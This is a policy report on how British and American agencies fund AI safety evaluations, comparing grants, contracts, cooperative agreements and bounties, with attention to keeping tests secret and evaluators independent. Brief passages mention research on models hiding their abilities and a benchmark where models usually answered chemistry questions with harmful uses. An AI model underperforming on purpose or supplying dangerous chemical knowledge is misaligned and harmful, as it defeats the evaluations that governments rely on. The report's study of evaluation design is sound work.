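Outside reviewers picked the 82 finalists, which made it hard for the institute to steer money to people it already knew. But the institute could fund almost any combination of those finalists. The panel's rankings are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how often the institute departed from them.

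This kind of review would make it harder to keep a test secret. A good proposal explains what the test contains and why models find it difficult, and each extra reader could leak it. The reviewers had duties of confidentiality, but if the institute had been buying tests by contract, it could have limited the proposals to a handful of its own staff.

### Open-source software and secret tests

Recipients of the Systemic grants own the intellectual property they create. In return, they must make "every reasonable effort" to share the knowledge with the public and release any software under an open-source licence. UKRI can agree to an exception in writing.

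These terms suit the programme's main purpose of building a field. The institute wanted to find researchers it had overlooked and connect them with each other and with government. One grant went to Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham to develop ways of investigating and learning from AI safety incidents. Such a method becomes more useful as more hospitals, rail companies and regulators adopt it, and a licence fee would slow its adoption.

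The same terms would ruin a held-out test. An Oxford team, for instance, won a grant to study and evaluate the safety of AI agents that operate a computer. If the team wrote 200 test tasks and published them, other researchers could find faulty tasks and correct the scoring, but AI developers could also train their models on the tasks.

A team could publish its testing software and ask UKRI for an exception to keep the tasks private, as most ARC-AGI-3 games are. But the team would still own the tasks and could give or sell them to a developer unless the exception forbade that. Under the standard British contract for AI services, by contrast, the government owns new tests from the start.

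The Alignment Project has different terms, at least for projects that the government pays for directly. Under DSIT's standard grant agreement, the recipient keeps ownership, and the intellectual property clause does not require open-source release. The department receives a free worldwide licence to publish the work, license it to others and sell products based on it. Any limits on the recipient's own publications are agreed case by case, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). A test could therefore be kept secret under this agreement if the secrecy were negotiated, but the institute says that the terms are typically not negotiable.

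### The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project

The three programmes differ most in size and in who could apply.

| | Systemic AI Safety grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Total money | £4 million in the first phase | £5 million | Over £27 million, with partners |
| Money per project | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes more |
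| Who could apply | UK-led teams, with up to 30% of the money for foreign partners | Universities and non-profits worldwide | Universities, non-profits and companies worldwide |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 100 in three months | Over 800 |
| Awards | 20 | No public figure | 60 |

The Challenge Fund aimed to be quicker than its predecessor. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists targets of two to four weeks for a first answer, about two weeks for applicants to improve the proposal, and up to four more for a decision, or about ten weeks at most. There seems to be no public record of whether the institute met these targets or which projects it funded. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the fund's total as £5 million, which would pay for between 25 and 100 grants at the advertised sizes.

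The AISI Challenge Fund at first paid researchers only when they had finished. After three months and some complaints, the AI Security Institute switched to monthly payments, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. Recipients still have to spend the money first and claim it back, which is hard for a small non-profit but not for a university.

The Alignment Project began with £15 million and attracted new backers during its first round. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists public funders including Canadian and Australian bodies, UKRI, and ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which all develop or sell advanced AI, also contribute. OpenAI is giving £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers are philanthropic funders and investors, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

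The only awards so far came on 19 February 2026, 204 days after the call opened and three months after the last planned decision date. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 101 reached the second stage. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, they received an average of £450,000 each.

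The winners include LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is building an AI system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to controlling AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose results researchers could predict more easily.

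Each backer of the Alignment Project's shared fund may score applications by its own criteria and use its own agreement, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Companies may receive investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant. Amii (2026), a Canadian research institute, says that the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme paid for two projects by Amii researchers. There seems to be no public record of how many of the 60 projects DSIT pays for, and therefore how many are subject to its terms.

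British subsidy law also limits how much grant money commercial evaluators can receive. An organisation that sells goods or services on a market may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 of a certain kind of public support over three financial years. Two grants of £200,000 would exceed that limit. Universities and most non-profits are not subject to it, which is partly why these programmes mainly fund people who usually produce research.

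In February 2026, UK ministers said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the next round would open that summer. According to the project's website, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### How much the institute steers

The rules for the Systemic grants once mention "tenders" and "re-tendering", presumably because someone copied the passage from a procurement document. The institute does, however, supervise its grants more closely than one might expect of a grant.

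Each Systemic project has an officer who checks that it follows the terms. Recipients send quarterly reports on measures agreed at the start, attend regular meetings with the institute and EPSRC, and present unfinished work to the other teams. They must report spending that differs from the yearly plan by more than 5%. They can get extra time only in exceptional circumstances under equality law. The funders may suspend payments if the reports are late or poor.

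All this is burdensome for a £200,000 grant, but mostly administrative. The additional conditions don't let the institute replace a team's research question.

The prospect of more money may have had a stronger influence. The first phase used £4 million of the £8.5 million, and the AI Security Institute said it would draw on the results when deciding what to fund next. A team hoping for a larger grant therefore had reason to notice which topics interested the officials at those meetings. The institute's blog lists no second phase up to late October 2026, so the larger grants may never have been awarded.

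DSIT's agreement for the Alignment Project gives the government much more direct control. The recipient may not change the funded work, but the department may change the work's scope or budget with reasonable written notice. It reviews each project monthly and can then cut the grant, rewrite the performance measures or demand an improvement plan. If it considers progress unsatisfactory, it can ask for money back, but it must first give the recipient a chance to fix any problems it considers fixable.

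Either side may end the agreement on 30 working days' notice (about six weeks). The department can therefore end one of these grants sooner than a standard contract for AI services, which requires 90 days' notice.

The institute also assigns one of its scientists as a "research sponsor" to each shortlisted applicant, to help improve the methods, scope and budget before the final application. Sponsors also assess first-round proposals, but they do not sit on the final panel, where they might argue for projects they helped write. After the award, the sponsor and the funded team typically speak every month.

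The Systemic grants would probably still count as grants under the American test of substantial involvement, but an Alignment Project award with an active sponsor would look more like a cooperative agreement. The department's written powers may matter less in practice, since there is no public record of it rewriting a project, and officials would probably be reluctant to redirect two Stanford physicists in the middle of their work. But a researcher who signs the Alignment Project agreement does not have the freedom that people usually associate with a grant.

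### Does freedom produce better research?

Some evidence from American cooperative agreements suggests that a funder's closer involvement can raise output. The best-known evidence for leaving researchers alone comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, with similar scientists funded by the NIH.

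The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses people instead of projects. At the time of the study, it appointed scientists for five years, let them change direction, tolerated early failure and gradually wound down its support if it did not renew them. A typical NIH grant paid for a defined project over three to five years, and a scientist with poor results would struggle to renew it.

The study compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the Howard Hughes scientists before the appointments. They then compared how each group's output changed afterwards, so that a lasting difference in talent would not count as an effect of the funding.

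The Howard Hughes appointments raised the number of papers scientists published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment. They moved into new topics more often, which is consistent with their taking bigger risks.

Manso's theory of innovation explains why a short deadline might discourage such risks. Suppose a familiar method succeeds in 60% of years. A new method has a 50% chance of working in its first year and, if it does, a 95% chance of working in the second. If it fails in the first year, the researcher returns to the familiar method. Over one year, the familiar method is better, with 0.6 expected successes compared with 0.5. Over two years, the new method is better, with 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.95) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 1.275 expected successes compared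 with 1.2. A researcher who will be judged after one year will therefore choose the familiar method.

The comparison was not a randomised experiment. Howard Hughes tries to pick people who are about to do their best work, and weighting by past results cannot fully remove that advantage. Its scientists also received generous funding and a famous title, which may have attracted good students and citations. The study therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from freedom alone.

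### From biology to AI evaluations

Even if freedom explains the whole effect, the British grants give researchers little of it. The Systemic grants lasted 12 months. The institute recommends four to six months for the Alignment Project grants it funds directly, though the programme's other projects can run for up to two years. A six-month project under DSIT's agreement would be reviewed every month, whereas a Howard Hughes biologist could work for years before a decision on renewal. In length and supervision, the British grants are closer to the NIH's, and often stricter, so officials would have to lengthen them before citing the study in their favour.

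Whether longer and freer grants would produce better evaluation research depends on the task. Research on whether a model is hiding its abilities resembles the biology in the study, because nobody yet knows how to measure this reliably and researchers may have to try several approaches that fail. When the task is to write another 50 hacking puzzles in an established format, the buyer already knows what it wants and gains little from giving the supplier more freedom.

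A bigger problem is that an AI test can be out of date within months, as ARC-AGI-3 was, whereas a biological discovery from 1998 may still be useful today. An evaluator given five years of freedom could produce a good test for models that are no longer in use. Patient funding makes more sense for the science behind tests, such as ways of estimating how far elicitation has fallen short, because that work can outlast any one model.

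Citations are also a poor guide to success in this field, because a secret test that showed a government that a model was dangerous might never be cited. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute could accept failures because it was backing dozens of scientists and needed only a few to make great discoveries. But an agency with one team working on its biological tests would have nothing to use if that team failed.

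Another difference is that the study covered biologists with excellent records, while the Systemic grants were aimed at newcomers. Newcomers may gain more from regular advice, or they may have unusual ideas that close supervision would discourage. The study provides no evidence for either possibility.

### Papers or tests?

A more practical objection is that grants pay for papers when the institute needs tests. The Alignment Project accepts papers as deliverables, as well as code, experiments and prototypes. Academic careers depend heavily on publications, and journals favour new ideas, so a researcher gets little credit for fixing broken tasks or updating software a year later. The Systemic grants end after 12 months, and nobody has to maintain a test after that. The bounty, by contrast, required notes for future maintainers from the outset.

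The funded projects give the objection some support. Only two of the 20 project titles in the Systemic programme mention evaluation in any form: the Oxford project on computer-operating agents and one at King's College London on how groups of AI agents cooperate. Others deal with trade unions, investment advice or the use of AI in judicial decisions. The three Alignment Project examples featured by the institute are about building or governing AI systems, not testing them.

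There is no clear public case of the institute adopting a test that one of these grants produced. The institute lists many benchmarks and testing tools on its blog but does not credit any of them to a grantee in the short descriptions. The nearest case is from 2024, before the first programme opened, when the institute funded the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers, partly about how to evaluate whether AI could automate their work.

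This evidence is weaker than it looks because the institute would not advertise a secret test, the Systemic projects probably ended only around April 2026, and many Alignment Project grants are still running. Research can also be useful without becoming a test. If a grantee finds a better way to detect that a model is holding back, the institute's staff or a contractor could build it into their own tests, and the institute might never say on its blog where the idea came from.

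The institute's main criteria for the first phase of the Systemic grants included finding promising directions for larger grants and building a shared understanding of the field. It did not promise tests, but it did want governments to take up new tools from the research quickly. That goal is much easier to check than the other two, and the institute could do so by publishing a list of the grant outputs its staff now use.

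## Cooperative agreements at the US standards institute

The cooperative agreement is the closest American equivalent of a British grant whose sponsor takes an active part in the research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the obvious agency to look at, since it researches how to measure AI systems and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

NIST can fund AI measurement through cooperative agreements, but there is no clear public example of it using one for a large evaluation project. Its best-known award of this kind is legally a grant, and CAISI has bought tests through ordinary procurement.

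### A "cooperative" centre funded by a grant

In September 2024, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million to set up the CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center, a joint centre for research on testing AI. Despite the centre's name, HigherGov's copy of the federal award record lists the award as a "project grant", and NIST also called it a grant in its announcement.

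The university promised a taxonomy of threats to large language models, better measures of how well models withstand attacks, and a suite of attacks for testing new models. NIST could use that suite itself, but the intended beneficiaries include industry, academia and the general public, so NIST could reasonably say it was supporting a public purpose rather than buying a test.

The award was due to run from 1 October 2024 to 1 October 2026. HigherGov's copy dates from October 2024, so it would not show an extension, and no other public record seems to show one. It is unclear whether the centre still receives NIST money.

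### What "substantial involvement" means

Carnegie Mellon's grant came from a programme that also awards cooperative agreements. The programme's later call, NIST's *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs* (2025), only briefly explains how grants and cooperative agreements differ. Under a cooperative agreement, NIST's involvement "will generally include collaboration with the recipient" in carrying out the approved work. The details depend on the award.

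Agreements at other agencies better show what is possible. *Public Contracting for Private Innovation* (Bruce, de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2018) describes one between the National Cancer Institute and GlobeImmune, a biotechnology company. Each side appointed a principal investigator, and the two were responsible for the science. The Department of Energy's model agreement includes "go/no-go" decisions, which let the department end a project when it reaches a milestone. In a biofuels agreement, the department required a company to announce its meetings and tests early enough for officials to attend.

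For an AI evaluation, this could mean that NIST and a university draw up the threat model together. NIST might approve ten sample tasks before the university writes a hundred. A NIST engineer could then spend a week trying to get higher scores than the university did from the same model, and catch weak elicitation months before the final report.

Applicants who want to work with NIST scientists or use NIST facilities must describe the plan in their application. NIST's managers must approve the plan, and the collaboration gives applicants no advantage in the competition.

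NIST has some control even under a grant. It usually commits only the first year's money for a longer project and decides at its sole discretion whether to continue funding it. HigherGov lists the full $6 million for Carnegie Mellon as committed from the start, so NIST seems to have given up that power in this case.

NIST accepts applications to the programme at any time, but it expects to make awards about 90 business days (roughly four months) after it finishes reviewing them. Recipients report on progress every six months, whereas DSIT reviews its Alignment Project grants monthly.

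### Who owns the results

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 governs inventions made with federal research money, including money from grants and cooperative agreements. It lets universities, other non-profits and small businesses own what they invent, and later presidential directions extended the policy to larger companies. In return, the government gets a free, permanent licence to use each invention or have others use it on the government's behalf. An agency can also force the owner to license an invention in some circumstances, such as when the owner makes no effort to bring it into use.

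Most evaluations contain little that anyone could patent, so the rules on copyright and data matter more for test questions, answer keys and code. Under the general rules for federal awards, the recipient can keep the copyright, but the government may reproduce, publish and use the work for federal purposes and authorise others to do so. CAISI could therefore run a university's tests on new models, or have a contractor update them, without buying them again.

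The government usually gets broader rights to data under a procurement contract than under a cooperative agreement. Szeliga explains in *Alternative Agreements For Research And Development With NASA* that NASA's standard contract lets the agency give new data to anyone for any purpose, including commercial use. Under a grant or cooperative agreement, NASA's licence normally covers federal purposes only.

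Neither set of rights keeps a test secret, because the recipient of a grant or cooperative agreement can publish its tasks or sell them to an AI developer unless the terms of the award prohibit it. NIST also asks recipients for a data management plan and for links to any data they make public.

Working closely with government staff complicates ownership further. If a NIST employee helps make an invention, NIST may keep the government's share of the rights and may put the invention in the public domain. Work that federal employees write as part of their jobs has no copyright in the US, so anyone who obtained a jointly written test might be free to copy parts of it.

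NASA's cooperative agreements offer a partial solution to the problem of keeping AI tests secret. According to Szeliga, the agency must keep proprietary information that its own staff produce under such an agreement confidential for up to five years. Five years would cover the useful life of most AI tests.

### Cooperative research and development agreements

The federal definition of a cooperative agreement specifically excludes cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), despite their similar name. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Cooperative Agreements SOP* (2018) reproduces this definition. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, but it cannot give its partner money, though the partner may pay the laboratory.

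NIST used cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) for the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which it launched in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. Members advised NIST on testing and risk management, which gave it expertise from most of the leading AI developers at little cost. But unpaid members have little reason to finish dull work, such as repairing a hundred faulty test questions.

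CRADAs are better suited to secrecy than grants, because the law allows a laboratory to withhold certain results from the public for up to five years. They can also help an agency get access to models. NIST says CAISI has voluntary agreements with several frontier developers for joint research and testing, although it does not specify their legal form. An agency could get access to an unreleased model through an unpaid agreement of this kind and pay outside testers through a separate contract.

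Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a commercial blog post, describes CRADAs as a more common way to work with CAISI than grants. This is plausible, but the post is weak evidence for it.

### Other transactions

An "other transaction" is an agreement that is not a standard procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Congress has authorized certain agencies to make them. Most of the usual purchasing rules do not apply, so the agency and its partner can negotiate terms that suit the project.

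The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612*, written for a programme that applies AI to science, includes options to pay for completed milestones or reimburse costs. It also has alternative patent terms and a choice between open and proprietary data.

This flexibility could help with a held-out test. An agency might pay for each batch of tasks on delivery, forbid the supplier to reuse them, and keep the right to change the test's subject if new models solved the first batch. But officials would have to negotiate terms that a standard contract already contains, and a small non-profit might need a lawyer to check them. CAISI does not appear to have used an "other transaction" agreement for an evaluation.

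### How CAISI bought biological and chemical tests

CAISI's award to SecureBio was a purchase. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* lists it as a basic ordering agreement, which sets the general terms for future purchases. The agency then places individual orders, much as British departments do with call-offs.

NIST's use of a procurement contract fits the 1977 Act, which bases the choice of legal form on who benefits. According to G2Xchange's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities of AI*, NIST said that its AI institute was testing frontier models before release and needed outside help. NIST was buying tests for its own use, so a grant or cooperative agreement would have been the wrong form.

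NIST ran an open competition under simplified rules for commercial services. It published an advance notice on 2 April 2025 and, according to GovernmentContracts.us' *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities of AI* (2025), asked for quotations on 22 April. At first it could not promise an award because it still needed approval under a presidential order on cutting costs.

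The agreements came on 14 August, 134 days after the first notice. GovContractFinder's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities of AI* (2025) puts the number of suppliers at five and names Battelle, Deloitte and Frontier Design Group. The other two are SecureBio and Signature Science (2025). SecureBio's first order, for $331,800, followed on 17 October, 198 days after the notice. Later orders should be quicker because the general terms are already in place.

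The agreements ran for one year, and NIST could extend them annually until August 2030. Their total ceiling was $3 million. If that covers all five suppliers for five years, it averages $120,000 per supplier per year, and SecureBio's first order used 11% of the $3 million.

In 2026, CAISI also planned to buy computing services. It wanted companies to host open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that it could test new ones soon after their release. CDO Magazine reports that suppliers would not be allowed to keep the data that passed through their systems. Without that condition, a hosting company could keep a copy of CAISI's secret test questions.

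### The MITRE centres

NIST's largest recent award in this area is harder to classify. In December 2025, it announced $20 million for the non-profit MITRE Corporation to set up two AI centres, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The centres' work includes developing AI evaluations. NIST referred to an "award", an "agreement" and a "partnership", but did not name the legal instrument.

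The money may have come through an existing contract. MITRE runs a cybersecurity research centre for NIST under a contract that lasts until 2029, which NIST originally set up so that it could order tasks as needed (MITRE 2024). MITRE (2025) presented the new centres as building on this role. A cooperative agreement would also fit how the work has been described. MITRE will work with NIST's experts, and one of its directors told CyberScoop that the centres would be "a true collaboration" (*NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity*).

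| Recipient | Date | Money from NIST | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consortium members | From February 2024 | None under the agreement | CRADA |
| Carnegie Mellon University | September 2024 | $6 million | Grant |
| SecureBio | August 2025 | $331,800 in its first order | Procurement, through a basic ordering agreement |
| MITRE | December 2025 | $20 million | Not stated |

### Evidence from 4,074 federal awards

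The best evidence on cooperative agreements comes from outside AI. Bruce and colleagues studied 4,074 research awards that US civilian agencies made to companies between fiscal years 2000 and 2011. Of these, 916 were cooperative agreements and 3,158 were grants.

They started from Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which a contractor may save money by cutting quality. Earlier research on prisons in two Brazilian states suggested a remedy. Private companies ran the prisons, but the government appointed a warden to each to check on quality. These prisons were at least as good as public ones and cost less.

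Supervising research requires understanding the science, so Bruce and colleagues expected agencies to choose cooperative agreements where they had suitable experts nearby. They also expected agencies to use them more for early-stage research, because an outsider can't easily tell whether such a project failed through bad luck or lack of effort.

Bruce and colleagues found the experts using 9.5 million records, each covering one federal employee for one year and listing where that person worked and which of 59 occupational groups they belonged to. They searched each project's description for words from the job titles in those groups, then checked whether the agency had matching staff within 100 miles. If a project needed three kinds of expertise and the agency had two of them nearby, the project scored 2/3.

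Both predictions held. An agency with every relevant kind of expertise nearby was about 11 percentage points more likely to choose a cooperative agreement than one with none. Agencies were also about 16 points more likely to choose one when all of a project's matching local staff worked in early-stage research than when none did.

In the raw data, about 33% of cooperative agreements led to at least one patent, compared with 7% of grants. But large companies received 75% of the cooperative agreements and only 13% of the grants, and companies with cooperative agreements tended to have more patents already.

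### Separating the agreement from the project

To deal with these differences, Bruce and colleagues first estimated how likely each award was to be a cooperative agreement, given the company's size and earlier patents, the funding, the type of research and the local experts. They then gave more weight to awards whose form was unusual for a project of that kind. In the basic version of this method, a cooperative agreement with an estimated likelihood of 20% counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, while one with a likelihood of 80% counts 1.25 times. This makes the two groups more alike before they are compared. The researchers also modelled each group's results separately.

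| Outcome per award | Estimated gain for existing cooperative agreements, compared with running them as grants | Estimated gain for existing grants, had they been cooperative agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one patent | 28 percentage points | 8 percentage points |
| Number of patents | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Patents plus later citations to them | 4.5 | 0.27 |

On these estimates, switching the grants to cooperative agreements would have raised the share that produced a patent from about 7% to 15%, still less than half the 33% for existing cooperative agreements. The agencies seem to have used cooperative agreements mainly for the projects that gained most from them.

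Agencies did not use cooperative agreements for everything, partly because staff time was limited. The agreements were less likely to produce patents where an agency was running many of them for each local researcher. Bruce and colleagues argue that turning a grant into a cooperative agreement could help that project a little but take staff attention away from other projects nearby.

The size of the main effect deserves some caution. The 28-point estimate is slightly larger than the raw gap of 26 points, even though company size and earlier patents should explain part of that gap. Weighting also corrects only for differences that researchers have measured. If officials had their own scientists supervise the most promising projects, some of the extra patents would reflect project quality.

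Bruce and colleagues think this unlikely because officials must justify their involvement in writing and risk penalties if they only pretend to take part. The results also held when the researchers allowed for differences between individual companies, and several other statistical methods gave similar results. Some of those methods assume that nearby experts affect patents only through the choice of agreement, which is debatable, since federal experts may work near strong universities or help companies informally.

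### From patents to AI tests

Patents are a poor measure of success for an AI evaluation. The cooperative agreements in the study were meant to produce inventions, so a patent was a reasonable sign that a project had worked. A good set of biological test questions would probably never lead to a patent, and applying for one would make a secret method public. Bruce and colleagues acknowledge that governments may value results other than patents.

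The study also left out procurement contracts, partly because the government often owns the resulting patents, so it cannot show whether CAISI would have got better biological tests from a cooperative agreement than from SecureBio's orders. It excluded universities too, and so would have left out Carnegie Mellon's centre.

Distance may also matter less, because a NIST engineer can run a university's test code from anywhere, while a biofuel plant is hard to inspect from far away. Pittsburgh is about 170 miles from NIST's main campus, so no one on that campus would count as a nearby expert under the study's main measure, though Bruce and colleagues got similar results with distances of up to 500 miles.

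The study's reasoning applies here better than its numbers do. If research on hidden abilities ends in a disappointing report, a funder may not be able to tell whether the researchers were unlucky or gave up too soon, but a government scientist who has worked on the project can. That involvement would add much less to a batch of routine hacking puzzles.

### Do CAISI and AISI have the experts?

An agency that uses a cooperative agreement without qualified staff has the power to interfere with work it does not understand. In *Public contracting for private innovation* (2019), the published version of the study, Bruce and colleagues advise agencies to use cooperative agreements only where government scientists with relevant expertise are near the company. The main tables of the 2018 version do not compare the benefit with and without such staff, so the exact size of their effect is uncertain.

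An agency often hires outsiders because it lacks expertise, but it needs expertise to supervise them. Bruce and colleagues cite a study of an information technology company that could outsource difficult mainframe projects more safely because its own engineers knew mainframes well. Their knowledge helped the company anticipate problems and judge the results.

AISI has had people who can do this. Its staff wrote the Inspect software, built dozens of cyber tests and reviewed the designs in its bounty. CAISI also has relevant experience. It leads evaluations of American and foreign AI systems, according to NIST, and it helped analyse a large red-teaming contest.

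It is much less clear whether either has enough specialists. There seem to be no readily available public figures for how many experts in biology, cyber security or elicitation each employs. CAISI's decision to buy biological and chemical tests suggests it needed more people in those fields, although an agency with several such experts might also buy tests so that they could spend their time testing models.

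Suppose an agency employs four biological evaluators and each cooperative agreement takes one day of an evaluator's time per week. Four agreements would use 20% of the team's time, and twelve would use 60%. If a developer then offered two weeks of access to a new model, the agency would have to neglect either the evaluation of that model or its partners in the agreements.

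## Whether a paid evaluator can stay independent

Close supervision can improve a test but make the evaluator less independent. A government scientist who works alongside the evaluator can notice weak testing early, but can also press the evaluator to drop an awkward finding.

The developer whose model is tested and the government that funds the test both have an interest in the result. An evaluator is independent of either one if that party cannot reward it for a good score or punish it for a bad one. Independence from the government also requires that the funder cannot suppress a result it dislikes.

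A funding instrument can make an evaluator more independent of developers but less independent of the government, or the reverse. Under a British contract for AI services, the government chooses the evaluator and pays the full cost, so the developer has little influence over the evaluator. But the government owns the tests and can end the work without giving a reason. The recipient of a US research grant is much freer to publish. But unless the award forbids it, the recipient may take money or free computing from the developers it studies.

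### Auditors chosen by their clients

The best evidence on the first kind of independence comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. The scheme's rules did include sensible safeguards: auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

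*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement at 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. At about half of the plants, chosen by lottery, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.

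In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees.

At the other plants, auditors made up many of the readings. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, most of them just below it. In re-checks, 59% of readings were over the limit.

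The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Better auditors cannot explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if the regulator learned how much they polluted. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extreme readings at plants under the old system inflate the average reduction, and capping them lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

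The researchers tested the four changes only as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant can bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks, and an auditor who needs the plant's business next year has a reason to be lenient despite occasional checks.

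Gujarat extended the reforms across the state in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, describes software that assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits a plant. The plants pay a fixed price.

### What funders of AI tests could copy

| Feature | Grant | Procurement contract | Cooperative agreement | Bounty or prize |
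|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of evaluators to models | Difficult, because applicants propose their own projects | Possible if several suppliers share one agreement and its rules allow a lottery | Possible if the agreed plan allows it | Organisers can hide which company made each model |
| Payment from a central pool | Yes, if developers don't contribute | Yes | Yes, if developers don't contribute | Yes, if developers don't contribute |
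| Random re-checks | Only if the award requires the recipient to share its tests | Yes, as a condition of acceptance | Yes, and government scientists can do them | Judges already check each claimed success |
| Bonus for accuracy | A poor fit, because grants pay for effort | Yes | A poor fit, for the same reason | Pays for failures found, not for an accurate overall picture |

Of the four types of funding, procurement contracts can adopt the most safeguards for an evaluator's independence. For example, CAISI's agreement for biological and chemical tests has five suppliers, so the agency could in principle pick one at random to test the next model.

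The lottery would do little to protect independence if the developer could veto the result. Access to unreleased models is mostly voluntary in Britain and the United States, so a company could welcome a lenient evaluator and find reasons to delay a strict one. Developers would have to agree beforehand to accept whichever evaluator was drawn. The European Commission needs their agreement less because it can appoint its own experts under the AI Act.

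Re-checks deter shortcuts only if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. Suppose an evaluator can save £20,000 by skipping a week of elicitation, and the agency re-checks one evaluation in five. Even if every re-check exposes the shortcut, the evaluator gains on average unless getting caught costs it more than £100,000 (£20,000 ÷ 0.2). On a small contract, most of that penalty would have to come from the loss of future work. This threat is credible for a regular supplier, because an evaluator that completes ten evaluations has an 89% chance of facing at least one re-check (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

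Re-checks are also less conclusive for AI than for pollution. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney in the same way, but a second team of AI evaluators measures only the capabilities it manages to draw out of the model. If it gets a much higher score, the first team probably didn't try hard enough to draw them out, but if both teams get low scores, both may have missed capabilities the model has.

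The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar system for the United States. A federal clearinghouse, funded by fees from AI companies, would accredit and oversee auditors and assign them neutrally to the companies. But companies would choose whether to pay the fees, and a developer that expects a bad result has an obvious reason not to. In Gujarat, by contrast, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity.

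### Evaluators with several clients

Few organisations can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, so the same ones tend to work for several governments. When SecureBio announced its European contract, it mentioned its earlier contract from CAISI but no work for AI developers, although AI companies use its virology test.

The public can't tell from the press announcement how much of SecureBio's income, if any, comes from the companies whose models it helps governments assess. A press announcement isn't meant to be a declaration of interests, and there is no sign that SecureBio's commercial ties have affected its results.

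Even an unbiased evaluator creates a risk when governments share it. If SecureBio misjudged what a novice needs to make a pathogen, two governments could make the same mistake and take each other's results as confirmation.

Scale AI's commercial ties are more visible. Scale builds testing systems for government and private clients. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025. In October 2026, Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI under a cooperative research and development agreement.

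According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject and Scale kept the data secret from developers. The roughly 30 leading models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model got about 67%. Even when models recognised that a question could have a harmful use, they usually answered it.

NIST could not pay Scale under this kind of agreement. The government got a test at little cost, but Scale had to rely on its investors and other clients for money. Any Scale results on Meta's models would be easier to trust if someone without ties to Meta re-checked them.

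The Gray Swan contest had a similar problem, because three developers helped pay for attacks on their own models. Gray Swan listed the developers and the UK institute as supporters but didn't state how much each paid.

The models had false names, breaking any of them earned the same reward, and the judges came from government. These features removed much of the danger. The shared prize fund resembled Gujarat's central pool in these respects.

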